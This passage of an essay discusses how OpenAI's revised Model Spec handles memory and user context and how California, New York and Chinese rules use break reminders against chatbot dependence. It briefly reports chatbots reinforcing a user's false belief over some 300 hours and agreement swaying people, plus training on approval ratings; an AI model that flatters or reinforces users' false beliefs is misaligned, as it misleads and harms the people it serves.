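The next major revision came a year later. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company reorganised the Spec around five values. One of them, facilitating human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

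The revision also has a new part on how a model should use earlier conversations, stored memories and files. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article for IT professionals, sets out its main principles:

- The model should not use context "merely because it is available", and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date or easy to misread.
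- A request made once, in one situation, is not a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- The model should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred.
- When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, it should state its assumption or ask.
- If users ask how it used their context, it should answer fully and accurately.

In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed. That invoice may look fine on its own, and the agent has a reason to stop only because it differs from earlier ones. In another example, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

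These principles would allow an assistant with memory to help the woman in the new city. Suppose it has a record that she turned down dinner with a colleague and later slept for four hours after a long chat. It could mention both and ask whether she is seeing much of other people. It should not silently label her as dependent and start treating her differently, because the label would be its own inference. This protects her from a wrong diagnosis, but it also means the assistant should hold back when the evidence is thin, as it usually is early on, when stepping in would be easiest.

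OpenAI takes a similar position on regret. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This approach might have helped the people in the Claude study who regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted.

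Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one. He criticises many of its new examples because the considerations in each all point to the same answer, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. This matters a lot for gradual harms, which are nearly all difficult cases. For example, people generally agree that an assistant shouldn't reveal a pregnancy to colleagues, but they disagree about whether it should comment on a skipped dinner.

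The Model Spec makes commitments about OpenAI itself, including a promise not to optimise responses for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. No transcript could confirm that OpenAI keeps these commitments. Even the rules about the model describe an aim, and KIberblick notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Laws that depend on time

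Lawmakers can't rely on a model's judgment in the same way, because a court must be able to tell whether a company complied. California and New York therefore chose requirements that are easy to measure. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules in December 2025 that combine a time limit with an assessment of the user.

| | Who gets reminders | When | What the reminder covers |
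|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours of continuing use | Taking a break, and that the chatbot is not human |
| New York, companion law, in force since November 2025 | All users | At the start, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours of continuing use | That the user is not talking to a human |
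| China, draft of December 2025 | All users of human-like AI services | After two hours of continuous use | Pausing use |

The two American laws also define the products they cover by a pattern of behaviour. New York's definition includes remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. California's covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship across many interactions. A regulator therefore has to look at how a product behaves over time to decide whether either law applies, even though the duty is only to show a notice.

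Both states also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also requires them to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. This aggregate count is ambiguous, because a rise could mean that more users are in crisis, that the company has more users, or that its detector has improved.

The Chinese draft comes closest to a rule about dependence itself. It would require providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, and to intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. It would also forbid them from designing a service to replace social contact.

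### Would a reminder change anything?

Most people would never see a three-hour reminder. No participant in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged half an hour a day, and many conversations in the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm were short.

If the time limit restarts with each session, a person could talk to an AI companion for two hours and 50 minutes every evening, or 85 hours a month, without reaching it. US law prohibits bank customers from deliberately splitting transactions to stay under the reporting limit, but nobody would want to prosecute people for ending their chats before a time limit.

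Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours, so a reminder every three hours could have reached him up to 100 times. California's reminders wouldn't have applied to him because he was an adult. A notice that ChatGPT wasn't human would probably have made little difference, because his false belief was about a formula, not about who wrote the messages. A suggestion to stop for the night might have helped more by giving him time to sleep or talk to somebody else.

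Experiments on related questions give little reason to think the "not human" notice will do much. People in the trial of warmer chatbots grew attached even though they were in a study of AI, and Cheng and colleagues found that agreement swayed people just as much when they thought it came from a machine.

The evidence on encouraging people to see others is weaker and inconclusive. In the ChatGPT trial, some of the text version's messages reminded users of the value of human connection, but text users ended up slightly more dependent than voice users with similar daily use. The researchers didn't assign the reminders at random, so other differences between text and voice could explain the result.

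A proper test would randomly give some people a break reminder and others none, then compare how long they stayed that evening, whether they came back sooner the next day, and how they slept. It would need to run for months, because people may read the tenth notice less carefully than the first. It should also look for harm, since people have grieved when companies changed their chatbots, and someone who has nobody else to talk to might find it painful to be reminded every three hours that they aren't talking to a person.

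### Too weak and too intrusive

Critics can object that these laws do too little or too much. Those worried about dependence can argue that a notice the user can dismiss in a second is nearly useless, and that it may let a company claim to have dealt with the problem while it continues to train the chatbot on approval ratings. Others can object, on grounds of freedom, that the state should not interrupt an adult who is writing a novel with an AI character at midnight.

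Both objections have some merit, and strengthening the rule to answer the first makes the second more serious. A timer requires very little information about the user. California's law requires slightly more, because it depends on whether the company knows that the user is a minor. This gives companies a reason either to check everyone's age or to avoid finding out which users are minors.

The Chinese draft would have companies act on signs of dependence, which is much closer to the actual harm, but a company can't assess someone's dependence without analysing what they write, often at their most private moments. Heavy attachment is also rare, so even a good detector can flag mostly people who don't have it. A forceful intervention could humiliate those people or stop them from confiding in anything again.

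A company could instead add up a person's hours over a week or month without reading any messages. That would identify someone who stops after two hours and 50 minutes each night, and it would require storing only one number per user. Someone who spent those evenings practising Spanish would have the same total, so the total could justify offering help but not concluding that anything is wrong.
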